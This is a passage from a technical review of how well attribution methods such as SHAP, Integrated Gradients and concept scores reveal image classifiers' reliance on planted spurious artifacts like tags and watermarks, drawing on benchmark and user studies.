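If the artifact dims the centre of a photograph, for example, a dark centre may come from the artifact or from a photograph that is dark overall. A network can distinguish the two by subtracting the average brightness of the centre from that of the edge. The edge is useful for this comparison even though it does not predict the label on its own. The gradient of the brightness difference has the same total size in both areas, so a faithful gradient map would put half of its attribution outside the dimmed region.

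Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. It has no statistical association with the target but improves the prediction by cancelling out irrelevant variation in another input. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reviews proofs that the gradient, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all give importance to suppressors, and presents this as a problem. It is a problem for someone who wants to know which features are related to the label, but a faithful explanation should give suppressors importance because the model uses them.

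The accuracy cap still proves that the network uses the artifact, but not that it uses nothing else. Detecting a white-and-black watermark requires less comparison with its surroundings than detecting a dimmed centre does, so low scores on watermarks are stronger evidence against a method than low scores on dimming.

### When the bird predicts the label too

Zhou and colleagues also raised r from 0.5 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which gradually made the bird informative again. They trained 120 networks on both similar and easily distinguished species, and all exceeded 95% accuracy. The artifact's share of attribution may reasonably fall as r rises, but no single value is correct, so they used the Shapley value to set a lower bound on that share.

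Let M be the pixels inside the artifact's region and O the original pixels outside it. Let a(·) be the network's expected accuracy when only the listed features are available. With two groups of features, the Shapley value of M is the average of what it adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second:

v(M) = ½ [a(M) − a(∅) + a(M ∪ O) − a(O)]

v(O) = ½ [a(O) − a(∅) + a(M ∪ O) − a(M)]

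With neither group, accuracy is 0.5. The artifact predicts the new label perfectly, so M alone gives the network's full accuracy p, and so do both groups together. The original pixels give at most r. Substituting these values gives v(M) ≥ ½(2p − r − 0.5). The two Shapley values add up to p − 0.5, so M's share of the total is at least

(2p − r − 0.5) / (2p − 1).

For a perfect classifier, p = 1 and the bound becomes 1.5 − r. At r = 0.7, if the original pixels alone give the full 70% accuracy, the artifact's value is ½(1 − 0.5 + 1 − 0.7) = 0.4 and the bird's is ½(0.7 − 0.5 + 1 − 1) = 0.1, so the artifact should get 80% of the attribution. If the original pixels give less than 70%, the artifact's share should be higher.

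SHAP's attribution to watermarks fell clearly as r rose. The gradient also followed the predicted range for watermarks, but only on images that had one. The researchers did not see this trend for the other artifacts, even with SHAP, which is supposed to approximate Shapley values. Whether the two species looked alike also made no clear difference.

These mismatches are weaker evidence than the results at r = 0.5, because the bound depends partly on the dataset rather than the network. To compute a(M), Zhou and colleagues compare the network's answer for one image with the label of another image that has the same content in M. All images with the watermark share a label, so this comparison always gives accuracy p, whether or not the network uses the watermark. At r = 1, even if a network recognised the birds and ignored the watermark, the bound would require at least half of the credit to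 go to the watermark. A faithful map would fail the test because it would give the watermark no credit. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a(M) = p is counterintuitive and leave open whether it is reasonable.

### Setting the network's weights by hand

Designing the data does not fully determine what a network learns from it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) demonstrate this in *AttributionLab* with a dataset of two training images. One shows a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the top left corner. The other shows a circle in the centre and another near the bottom right corner. Their network classified both images correctly. When they tested the objects separately, its accuracy was still 100% on those near the corners but only 50% on the central ones, so it had learned to ignore the centre.

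Zhang and colleagues direct this objection at several earlier benchmarks, including the bird experiments. It is a serious problem for any score that requires a map to cover the whole designed region, such as intersection over union, but it affects Attr% less. If a network uses only the letters "IMG" and ignores the digits, a map that marks only those three letters still has all its attribution inside the region.

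Their own solution is to set the network's weights by hand. The network names the most common foreground colour in an image of coloured patches on a dark grey background. Its first layers contain a detector for each colour, which outputs 1 if the red, green and blue values all match and 0 otherwise. The later layers count the matching pixels. Every foreground pixel therefore matters, and every pixel of a given colour matters equally. Pixels of the target colour count towards the answer and pixels of competing colours count against it. The network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, which makes it comparable in size to a small trained network.

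The researchers compared each map with the known relevant pixels using the F1 score, which combines the share of the attribution that falls on those pixels with the share of those pixels that the map covers. They set the pass mark at 0.5.

- DeepSHAP, another approximation of SHAP, passed when they ignored the sign of the scores. It failed when they scored positive and negative contributions separately, so it found the relevant pixels but often confused evidence for a colour with evidence against it.
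- LIME's result depended on how it divided the image into superpixels. It failed with one segmentation algorithm, passed with another, and passed even at a stricter mark of 0.6 with a third, the Segment Anything model.
- Integrated Gradients failed with a black baseline and passed when the baseline matched the background, whose colour values were 20 out of 255 instead of 0.
- Grad-CAM passed for positive evidence, though the researchers smoothed the reference regions to allow for its coarse maps.

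Integrated Gradients had the most striking result, because a barely visible change in its baseline determined whether it passed. Real photographs have no single background colour to use as the baseline, so the right baseline is usually unknown.

Zhang and colleagues also used the network to test deletion-type scores. They gave the network extra channels that respond unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as a trained network might. They then calculated the rank correlation between each score's ranking of the attribution methods and the ranking based on the known relevant pixels, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

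| Score | Without the unpredictable response | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Insertion adds pixels back in order of importance, and Sensitivity-N compares the total attribution of randomly chosen pixels with the effect of changing them. All three agreed less with the true ranking when the altered images made the model behave in unfamiliar ways, and Insertion's ranking became essentially unrelated to the true one.

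Because nobody trained the hand-built network, its counting mechanism may differ from anything a network learns from photographs, and Zhang and colleagues concede that it does not fully resemble a trained model. They also say that the test can only reveal failures, since a method that passes it may still be unfaithful elsewhere. The bird networks, by contrast, were trained realistically, but the researchers know only which region the networks must use, not how they use it.

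### A limit on SHAP and Integrated Gradients

Experiments with particular networks leave open whether a better implementation could fix these methods. Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim, in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, prove a limit that applies to a whole family of methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. These methods share two properties:

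- Completeness: the scores for an image add up to the difference between the model's output for that image and its output for the baseline, or its average output if there are many baseline images.
- Linearity: if a model is the sum of simpler models, its scores are the sums of their scores.

The theorem concerns someone who uses the scores to decide between two hypotheses about how the model behaves near a given image, such as whether a small change to a feature would affect the output. It also assumes that the class of possible models is moderately rich, which essentially means that a model can be changed away from the image, where the baseline lies, without changing its behaviour near the image. Neural networks easily satisfy this assumption.

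Under these assumptions, every decision rule based on the scores satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Sensitivity is the probability of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the probability of correctly reporting its absence, each taken for the model where it is lowest. Their sum is at most 1, a value that random guessing already reaches. A rule that detects the behaviour at least 90% of the time in every model that has it must therefore raise a false alarm at least 90% of the time for some model that doesn't.

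An example with a one-pixel image shows why. Two models output 0 for the black baseline and 0.8 for the pixel's actual brightness of 0.5. One model's output is flat between brightnesses of 0.4 and 0.6, so a small change to the pixel has no effect, while the other's rises steeply over the same range. Completeness requires a score of 0.8 for the pixel in both models, so no rule that uses only the score can distinguish them.

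One corollary applies the theorem to spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray. A non-zero score from SHAP or Integrated Gradients, if computed exactly, still shows that the model responds to the pixel somewhere, because both methods give zero to a pixel that the model ignores everywhere. But the model may not respond to the pixel near this image, and a zero score does not prove that the model ignores it. The theorem also concerns the least favourable models, which training may rarely produce, so SHAP could still beat chance on the birds.

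The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, because the gradient is not complete. The gradient can correctly describe the effect of a very small change, but Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) show in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that it may reveal little about larger changes. They call an explanation informative if, given the prediction, it rules out some pattern of predictions on other randomly drawn inputs. For the class of all differentiable functions, the gradient is never informative, because a function can have any slope at one point and still take the same values at all the other sampled points. It becomes informative if the slope is bounded and cannot change arbitrarily fast. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative when depth is limited. Günther and colleagues prove these results for tabular data and leave their consequences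 for image classifiers to future work.

Bilodeau and colleagues propose instead to define the question precisely and then query the model directly, changing the feature many times and recording the outputs. Testing for a suspected watermark this way takes little computation, because comparing the outputs with and without it may be enough. But this only works if someone already suspects the watermark, and the main reason to use a heat map is to find features that nobody suspected.

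## Radiographs with a tag the examiner has not been told about

An engineer who receives a network that others trained may not know which feature to suspect. Adebayo and colleagues designed their 2022 study around such a person. In their example, she has to assess a network that detects knee arthritis in radiographs, without knowing that it relies on a hospital tag in the image.

*Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models* (Adebayo, 2022) describes two options for the examiner. She can list features that the network might wrongly use and test each one. This fails if the tag isn't on her list, and it misleads her if the explanation method raises false alarms about features that are on it. Or she can look at explanations for ordinary images and hope to notice something odd. If those images don't contain the tag, this works only if the explanations look abnormal even when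 the feature the network relies on is missing.

### Three signals and a spurious score

Adebayo and colleagues altered the training set with a contamination function, which adds a signal to an image if its label is a chosen class. They used three signals: a tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, and a Gaussian blur of the background. Each signal predicted only one class.

The researchers trained networks on three tasks. The first was to sort radiographs of children's hands into five age groups, from infancy to post-puberty, using 12,282 training images. The second was to sort knee radiographs into five grades of arthritis, using 5,778 training images. The third was to sort photographs of dogs into ten breeds. The signal marked the pre-puberty group in the hand radiographs and grade 2 in the knee radiographs. The researchers used a small six-layer network and a ResNet-50, and trained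 five of each kind from different random starting weights.

Their reliance check is the spurious score. For a signal c that predicts class j, it is

SC = P( f(x with c added) = j | f(x) ≠ j ),

where f(x) is the class the network predicts for image x. Suppose the network puts 100 untagged hands in other age groups, and 90 of them switch to pre-puberty when the tag is added. The score is then 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues call a network "spurious" if its score is above 0.85 for one of the signals, and "normal" if its score is below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

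Because the tag conflicts with the rest of the image, a high score means that the network gives the tag more weight than the appearance of the hand. The thresholds leave out every network that scores between 0.1 and 0.85, so the study doesn't cover partial reliance, which may well be more common in practice. A "normal" network could still rely on some other spurious feature in the data, as Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge.

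### Which maps the measures compare

Using both kinds of network, and images with and without the signal, the researchers defined three measures and a variant. Each is the similarity between two explanations, or between an explanation and the ground-truth region.

| Measure | Explanation from | Compared with | A high value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal measure (K-SSD) | Spurious network, image with the signal | Ground-truth region | The method marks a signal that the network uses |
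| Cause-for-concern measure (CCM) | Spurious network, image without the signal | Normal network, image without the signal | The method gives no warning if the signal is absent |
| False-alarm measure (FAM) | Normal network, image with the signal | Spurious network, image with the signal | A sound network looks like a flawed one |
| False-alarm variant (FAM-GT) | Normal network, image with the signal | Ground-truth region | The method marks a signal that the network ignores |

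For heat maps, the similarity is SSIM. These are the results for the tag on the hand radiographs:

| Method | K-SSD | CCM | FAM | FAM-GT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

Guided Backprop is the best method by the known-signal measure and the worst by the other three. Its maps match the tag well when the network relies on the tag (0.81), but its maps for the normal network are also fairly similar to those for the spurious network on the same images (0.68). An engineer who saw only the 0.81 would choose the method most likely to wrongly suggest that a network relies on the tag. The similarity between the two networks' maps fits the 2018 finding that Guided Backprop's maps hardly depend on the weights in a network's upper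 layers.

The other methods raise false alarms too. Across all tasks and methods, FAM-GT for the tag is above 0.4. The most useful quantity is probably the difference between K-SSD and FAM-GT, since it shows how much better a map matches the tag when the network actually uses it:

| Task | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
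| Knees | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Dogs | −0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On the dog task there is almost no difference, and for the gradient the difference has the wrong sign. The known-signal scores for this task are the highest of the three (0.71 to 0.88), so on their own they look like a success. By this comparison Guided Backprop is no worse than the other methods, which complicates the case against it. Much of what its maps show is unrelated to reliance, but the maps do change somewhat when reliance changes. A tag may also attract attribution just because it is conspicuous, and testing this would take separate experiments.

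### What a low cause-for-concern score means

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from CCM that the heat maps do not reveal the tag or the stripes to someone who doesn't know about them. The CCM values support this less clearly than the paper suggests. A high CCM would mean that the flawed network's maps look normal, but for three of the four methods on the hands, CCM is between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity on the paper's scale. So the two networks' maps differ even when the image has no tag.

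The difference may still be useless to the engineer. She has only one network and no normal one to compare it with, so she would have to recognise from the map alone that it is abnormal. The difference may also have nothing to do with the tag, because two normal networks with different starting weights could produce maps just as dissimilar. The paper does not report that comparison.

CCM also assumes that the examiner sees only images without the signal. That is realistic if the signal is rare or if her test images come from another hospital, but too pessimistic if the signal is common. If a fifth of the images carry a tag, as among the horse photographs, a random sample of ten has an 89% chance of including at least one tagged image. She could then see the tag highlighted without having suspected it. Whether she would take this as a warning depends on how people interpret such highlighting,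 and FAM-GT results suggest that explanations of a sound network would often highlight the tag too.

### Blur defeats the heat maps even when people know about it

For the background blur, K-SSD is between 0.13 and 0.35 across all tasks and methods. Guided Backprop, which was best on the tag, scores lowest on the hand radiographs, at 0.13. FAM is between 0.33 and 0.73, and the spurious network's map usually resembles a normal network's map more than it resembles the correct answer. Knowing about the blur in advance would not help much. Zhou and colleagues found something similar on birds, where SHAP responded far better to watermarks than to the subtler artifacts.

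The exact figures are doubtful, though, because a separate table for the hands in the appendix gives blur scores from 0.49 to 0.92 for what seems to be the same comparison under another name. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Its text consistently describes the blur as a failure.

### Concept scores and training-example rankings

TCAV needs a list of concepts. For the hand radiographs, the researchers used six anatomical regions that radiologists inspect to judge bone age, such as the wrist and the finger joints. A board-certified radiologist annotated the example images. The researchers then compared concept rankings with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of values could plausibly come from the same distribution.

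When the list of concepts included the planted signal, TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes but not on the blur. When the list included only anatomical concepts, the concept rankings did not differ significantly between spurious and normal networks for any signal. This doesn't prove that the rankings are the same, but it gives an engineer nothing to act on. TCAV gave fewer false alarms than the heat maps, since it correctly indicated that the normal networks did not rely on the planted signals.

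Software can propose the concepts, which avoids the need for a list. ACE, a method of this type, cuts images into segments and tests groups of similar segments as concepts. It can't test a concept that its segmentation misses, and when Adebayo and colleagues tried the segmentation step, it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

The training-example rankings used influence functions. The influence of training image xᵢ on test image xₜ is

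I(xₜ, xᵢ) = −∇ℓ(xₜ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(xᵢ),

where ℓ is the loss (the training penalty for a wrong answer), the gradients are with respect to the network's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The formula estimates how the loss on the test image would change if the training image counted slightly more. A negative value means that the training image helps. Adebayo derives it on the assumption that the loss is strictly convex, meaning that it has a single lowest point, which is not true of deep networks. The researchers therefore applied it to a linear model that they had trained to imitate the network. The outputs of the two had a correlation of 0.87, so the rankings explain a good but imperfect copy.

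When the test image contained the signal, images with the same signal filled more of the top ranks for a spurious network than for a normal one. This held for all three signals, including the blur. But the user has to pick a test image with the signal and then notice what the top-ranked images have in common, which is hard when the signal is a blur.

A standard quality score for these rankings can mislead the examiner further. The identical class metric is the share of top-ranked training images that belong to the test image's true class, and a high share normally counts as a good sign. This share went up for the spurious networks. Every tagged training image is a pre-puberty hand, so a network that matches images by their tags will also appear to match them by class.

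### Two hundred people, half of the conditions with a warning

The researchers also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Participants used the five-point scale of the 2020 study, on which 5 is the most favourable, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. The researchers randomly assigned them either to a group that heard about possible spurious signals or to a "blinded" group that did not. The explanations came from SmoothGrad, TCAV or influence functions, and a control condition showed only the predictions. These are the median ratings:

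| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only participants who had both the warning and TCAV's concept scores rejected the spurious model, with a median of 2. Without the warning, no group conclusively rejected it. The warning did not change either median for SmoothGrad, which is surprising because a person who knows about a tag only has to check whether the map highlights it. TCAV probably has an advantage here because its scores are named, so a reader who has heard about a tag can look up "tag" instead of interpreting a pattern of bright pixels.

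Even without the warning, all three explanations lowered the median rating for the spurious model from 4 to 3, and the paper marks these results as statistically significant. With influence functions, the normal model's median was also 3, so people may have become more cautious about both models. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the normal model's median stayed at 4. That is some sign that people could tell the two models apart, but a neutral rating would not keep a flawed model off the market. A small change in the underlying ratings can also shift a whole-number median from 4 to 3.

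A recommendation may not be the best measure of what people noticed, either, as the 2020 study had already suggested.

### A classifier that reads the explanations

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that people's failure to find a signal does not show that the explanation lacks the information. They replace the human reader with a second classifier, which predicts from an explanation whether a spurious or a clean network produced it. The explainer divergence score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from networks it has not seen before, with 0.5 being chance. Because every method gets the same kind of score, researchers can compare a heat map directly with a concept method.

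The idea comes from information theory. If spurious and clean networks are equally common, a reader starts with one bit of uncertainty about which kind produced an explanation. The best possible classifier reduces its average loss, measured in bits, to

1 − D(explanations from spurious networks, explanations from clean networks),

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between distributions. It is 0 if the explanations of the two kinds of network have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. Real classifiers fell too far short of the ideal for the loss to give a reliable estimate of D, which is why the paper reports accuracy.

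Cardozo and colleagues used two collections of computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. The planted artifacts were a small square in the top left corner, a vertical stripe, and Gaussian noise over the whole image. For each artifact they trained 100 spurious and 100 clean networks. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each.

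They first tried the measures on made-up explanations whose quality they controlled. An "ideal" heat map marked the stripe, or the place where it belonged, whenever a spurious network would use it, and marked the shape otherwise. A "random" heat map was pure noise.

| Made-up heat map | EDS | K-SSD | CCM | FAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.823 | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.990 |
| Random | 0.512 | 0.965 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

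EDS correctly gives the noise a score near chance, while the SSIM-based measures score it almost the same as a perfect explanation. This weakens the numerical evidence in the radiograph study, at least for heat maps. The problem may not carry over fully, because SSIM depends on how strong the noise is and how the maps are scaled. Adebayo and colleagues had measured an SSIM below 0.00023 for two images of Gaussian noise, almost the opposite result.

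The real explanation methods were Integrated Gradients for heat maps, TracInCP for training-example rankings, and Concept Model Extraction (CME) for concepts. The "unrelated" columns below show the hardest cases, where the image has no artifact and belongs to a class that the artifact never predicted.

| Dataset and artifact | Integrated Gradients, all | Unrelated | TracInCP, all | Unrelated | CME, all | Unrelated |
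|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 79.9% | 59.0% | 88.7% | 86.0% | 71.5% | 57.8% |
| dSprites, stripe | 83.1% | 68.9% | 88.1% | 82.9% | 70.7% | 59.6% |
| dSprites, noise | 71.7% | 61.0% | 79.5% | 70.7% | 74.4% | 65.2% |
| 3dshapes, square | 100% | 100% | 67.5% | 61.5% | 59.5% | 56.2% |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 99.6% | 99.7% | 86.7% | 84.4% | 72.0% | 63.6% |
| 3dshapes, noise | 98.7% | 98.4% | 70.3% | 64.5% | 56.9% | 56.6% |

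Every score is above chance. The most striking are for Integrated Gradients on 3dshapes, where the classifier identified spurious networks almost perfectly from maps of unrelated images. CCM for the square in the same experiment was 0.828, which on the 2022 scale would mean that the maps looked too similar to reveal the correlation. So heat maps can contain detectable traces of a planted correlation even when the artifact is absent, and SSIM can miss them.

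These maps would not necessarily help the engineer. The classifier learned from 70 spurious networks with the same artifact as those in the test, and she would have to know the artifact already to build such a training set. A test closer to her situation would train the classifier on squares and stripes and then apply it to networks that rely on something else, but the reported scores come from a separate classifier for each artifact.

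An explanation can score 100% without being faithful. The ideal heat maps are identical for spurious and clean networks on unrelated images, so the score there is at chance (0.492). The real maps reached 100%, so they must differ in some other way. Cardozo and colleagues suggest that the artifact may have changed how the network processes every image, and add that a person looking at the maps would see no obvious sign of it. Such a trace carries information about how the network was trained, but it doesn't identify the square as the reason for a decision.

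Sun (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, is more optimistic about existing explanation techniques. SHAP and Attri-Net, a model designed to be interpretable, performed best in that comparison, and Sun concludes that they can reliably identify faulty behaviour. The radiograph study tested neither, so its negative results may partly reflect its choice of four gradient-based methods.

### Peeky and Stretchy

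Two4Two is a set of synthetic images made for tests with people. Participants have no prior expectations about how a classifier should recognise its two animals, Peeky and Stretchy. Each animal consists of eight blocks, four for the spine and four for the legs. Peeky has one pair of legs shifted inwards, and Stretchy has the same pair shifted outwards. The researchers can also vary the animal's colour, block shape, posture and background, and can make any of these predict the class.

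In an early trial reported in *Two4Two*, Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt (2021) showed 30 people a grid of images sorted by the classifier's score. While 83% recognised that the classifier used the position of the limbs, only 43% found a planted colour bias and 47% a planted rotation bias. Both biases influenced the classifier, but enough people missed them that a better explanation could help.

*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) used a more complicated design. The leg positions of the two animals overlapped slightly, so the legs alone could not settle every case. In that overlap, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue, so the network could classify more accurately by using colour. Block shape also correlated with the class, but only where the legs already made the answer clear. Background and posture were independent of the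 class.

To check what the network had learned, the researchers changed one attribute at a time and recorded how the output changed. R² is the share of the variation in those changes that a straight-line relationship with the attribute explains.

| Attribute | Predictions that flipped | Median change in output | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 2.49 | 0.933 |
| Animal colour | 7.1% | 0.89 | 0.751 |
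| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.58 | 0.307 |
| Background | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.006 |
| Rotation | 3.5% | 0.67 | 0.001 |
| Bending | 3.6% | 0.61 | 0.000 |

Legs and colour clearly affect the network's output. The case for shape is less clear, because changing the animal's posture by rotating or bending it affects the output about as much. The difference is that rounder blocks tend to push the output one way, while a change of posture pushes it either way. Sixt and colleagues reasonably count shape as relevant and posture as irrelevant, but a participant who disagreed would not be badly wrong about the network.

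### A sorted grid as the opponent

Sixt and colleagues compared three displays, each with 50 images. The baseline, which showed nothing about the inside of the network, was again a grid of ordinary images in five columns, from "very certain" Peekies to "very certain" Stretchies.

The second display showed counterfactuals, which are images altered to change the network's output. The network was invertible, meaning that every internal representation z = φ(x) corresponds to exactly one image. Its output was wᵀz + b, so adding αw to z changed the output by αwᵀw. The researchers then converted the result back into an image with φ⁻¹(z + αw). Each row showed an animal gradually changing from one class to the other.

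The third display used example images and highlighted regions to show five concepts that an algorithm had extracted from the network's activations. The concepts correlated only weakly with the output (0.21 to 0.34).

The researchers recruited 240 people online, all with an academic degree, and kept 192 after excluding those whose written answers suggested they had misunderstood the task. Each person saw one display and judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

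| Display | Overall | Legs | Colour | Shape | Background | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | 84.5% | 100% | 82.3% | 90.3% | 79.0% | 71.0% |
| Sorted grid | 80.8% | 85.9% | 59.2% | 93.0% | 95.8% | 70.4% |
| Concepts | 32.2% | 45.8% | 32.2% | 32.2% | 18.6% | 32.2% |

Counterfactuals did not significantly outperform the grid overall (P = 0.441). They helped people find the colour bias, which was the hardest to see in the grid, but they also led more people to believe wrongly that the background mattered. The altered images had slight changes in background colour. The average background change, as measured by a separate network, was 0.045, compared with 0.44 for the animal's colour and 0.66 for its legs. Twelve participants noticed the change and took it as evidence that the background mattered.

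Participants who used the concepts did worse than guessing. Many expected a relevant feature to be highlighted fully and every time, but the display often highlighted the whole animal. Highlighting the whole animal doesn't show whether its colour, shape or legs matter, because all three occupy the same pixels. Heat maps have the same problem. The result doesn't contradict TCAV's success with the dog breeds, because the Two4Two concepts had no names, so participants had to work out what each one represented.

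Participants also needed some statistical sense to read the displays. Some dismissed colour because they had seen both blue and red animals in each class, and most of them missed the bias. The planted correlation between colour and class was imperfect, whereas a hospital tag that appears on every pre-puberty radiograph and no others could not be dismissed for this reason.

Sixt and colleagues asked participants about attributes rather than whether the model was fit for deployment, because people in their pilot studies would call a model fit even when they knew it was biased. Some of the 200 participants in the dog-breed study, which did ask whether they would recommend the model, may likewise have noticed the signal and recommended it anyway. But asking about attributes also has a drawback, because the questionnaire lists every candidate attribute. The people looking at Peeky and Stretchy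 had to decide whether colour mattered, whereas the engineer with the knee radiographs would first have to think of the tag.

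## Watermarks and triggers: learned cues or conspicuous marks?

A heat map that marks a tag the engineer had not thought of helps her only if it does so because the network relies on the tag. But a tag is also bright and sharp-edged, and a method that favours such objects would mark it for any network. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these two causes apart by training networks on the same photographs, with one watermark spread across the classes in three different ways.

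### One watermark, three training sets

The researchers used 4,800 photographs each of cats and dogs, all 128 × 128 pixels. The watermark is a translucent logo with some text near the top of the picture, and it covers 1,983 pixels, or about 12% of the image. In the "confounded" set, which has the planted correlation, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats carry the watermark. In the "balanced" set, half of each do, and in the third set no image does. The researchers trained 25 small convolutional networks on each set, using five random splits of the data and five sets of starting weights.

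They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen dog a higher "dog" score than a randomly chosen cat. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Training set | Confounded test images | Balanced test images | Test images without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

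The confounded networks clearly pass the reliance check, since their AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.79 on balanced images. It falls only to 0.86 on clean images, probably because AUROC depends only on how a network ranks the images. When no image has the watermark, none gets a higher "dog" score from it, so the ranking changes little. On balanced images, the watermark also raises the "dog" scores of half the cats, which disturbs the ranking more.

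These networks relied only partly on the watermark, however. A classifier that used only the watermark would reach an AUROC of 0.80 on confounded images, and the animals alone are enough for 0.90, so both cues were useful for classification. The spurious networks in the radiograph study relied more heavily on the tag, and nearly all of their predictions switched when it appeared.

### What each hypothesis predicts

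The researchers computed heat maps for every test image twice, with and without the watermark. Their score is the relative importance in the watermarked area:

RIW = (average absolute attribution per pixel in the watermark's area) / (average absolute attribution per pixel in the whole image).

RIW is Attr%, the measure used in the bird experiments, divided by the region's share of the image. An RIW of 1 means that the region's attribution is proportional to its size. Here the region covers 12% of the pixels, so an RIW of 2 means that it gets 24% of the attribution, and the highest possible RIW is about 8.3.

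| Hypothesis: maps mark the watermark because... | Predicted RIW |
|---|---|
| it carries information about the class | Much higher for confounded networks than for the others, and similar with and without the watermark, since at a fixed position its absence is equally informative |
| the network uses it to clean up other pixels (suppression) | Clearly higher for balanced networks than for those that never saw it, and slightly lower than for confounded ones |
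| it is new to the network | High only for networks that never saw it, and only on watermarked images |
| it is conspicuous (salience) | High on all watermarked images, with little difference between the training sets |

A fifth hypothesis was that none of these explains the maps, or that several do together.

The five attribution methods were Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP, LRP-ε, LRP-αβ and Deconvolution, an older relative of Guided Backprop. The LRP variants used the settings that had highlighted the watermark on the horse photographs. For comparison, the researchers also applied a Laplace filter, a simple edge detector. The middle columns below give the mean RIW on watermarked cats. The values for dogs are slightly lower.

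| Method | Confounded | Balanced | No watermark in training | Variance explained by watermark's presence | Variance explained by confounded or balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 | 45% | 2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 | 64% | 2% |
| GradientSHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 | 63% | 2% |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 | 67% | 3% |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 | 54% | 3% |
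| Edge detector | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 39% | 0% |

Without the watermark, the same area scored between 0.97 and 1.24 for every method and network. The score therefore depends heavily on the watermark's presence and very little on whether it predicted the class during training. Placing the watermark at random positions gave similar results. Clark and colleagues conclude that salience is the main cause, though they concede that novelty and information about the class may also contribute. Novelty must play some part, because the networks that had never seen the watermark had the highest RIW for all five methods, which salience alone doesn't predict.

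The 2% to 3% figures make the effect of training look smaller than it is. Half of the images in that calculation have no watermark, and the large gap between the two halves counts as unexplained variance. Among watermarked images alone, the supplement's means and standard errors imply that training explains roughly 10% of the variance for Integrated Gradients and almost 20% for LRP-αβ. So the maps contain some information about what the network learned, but the engineer has no second network to compare hers with.

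### Reversing the colour scale

The researchers repeated the experiment with the colour scale reversed, so that 0 stood for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest. The reversed pictures contain the same information, and networks trained on them performed about as well as the original ones. GradientSHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermarked area less attribution when the watermark was there than when it wasn't. Integrated Gradients did the same for the confounded and balanced networks. Only Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the area more attribution when the watermark was there.

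For Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP, the likely reason is the baseline. Both methods compare each pixel with a baseline of 0, which is black on the normal scale and white on the reversed one, so a light watermark is far from the baseline on the first scale and close to it on the second. AttributionLab had already shown, with a hand-built network, how much Integrated Gradients depends on the choice of baseline. "Salience" is therefore a slightly misleading name for what these methods respond to, since the watermark is equally conspicuous on both scales and the edge detector gives the same result on both. Clark and colleagues infer that raw pixel values matter more than edges.

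A second study planted a correlation between class and the brightness of the whole picture. It used 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, split into channels for hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded set, the researchers darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. In the balanced set, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. The confounded networks relied on brightness much more than the networks in the watermark study relied on the watermark, since their AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced images.

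The score was the attribution on the lightness channel divided by the average for the three channels. For four of the five methods, scores were higher for brightened images and lower for darkened ones, regardless of the training set. A network that had learned "dark means animal" should give darkness as much weight as brightness, so those methods did poorly. Only deconvolution behaved as a faithful method should. Its scores did not change with lightness in the balanced and baseline networks, and they rose slightly for both dark and bright images in the confounded networks. It had shown no such advantage on the watermark.

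### Did the other networks ignore the watermark?

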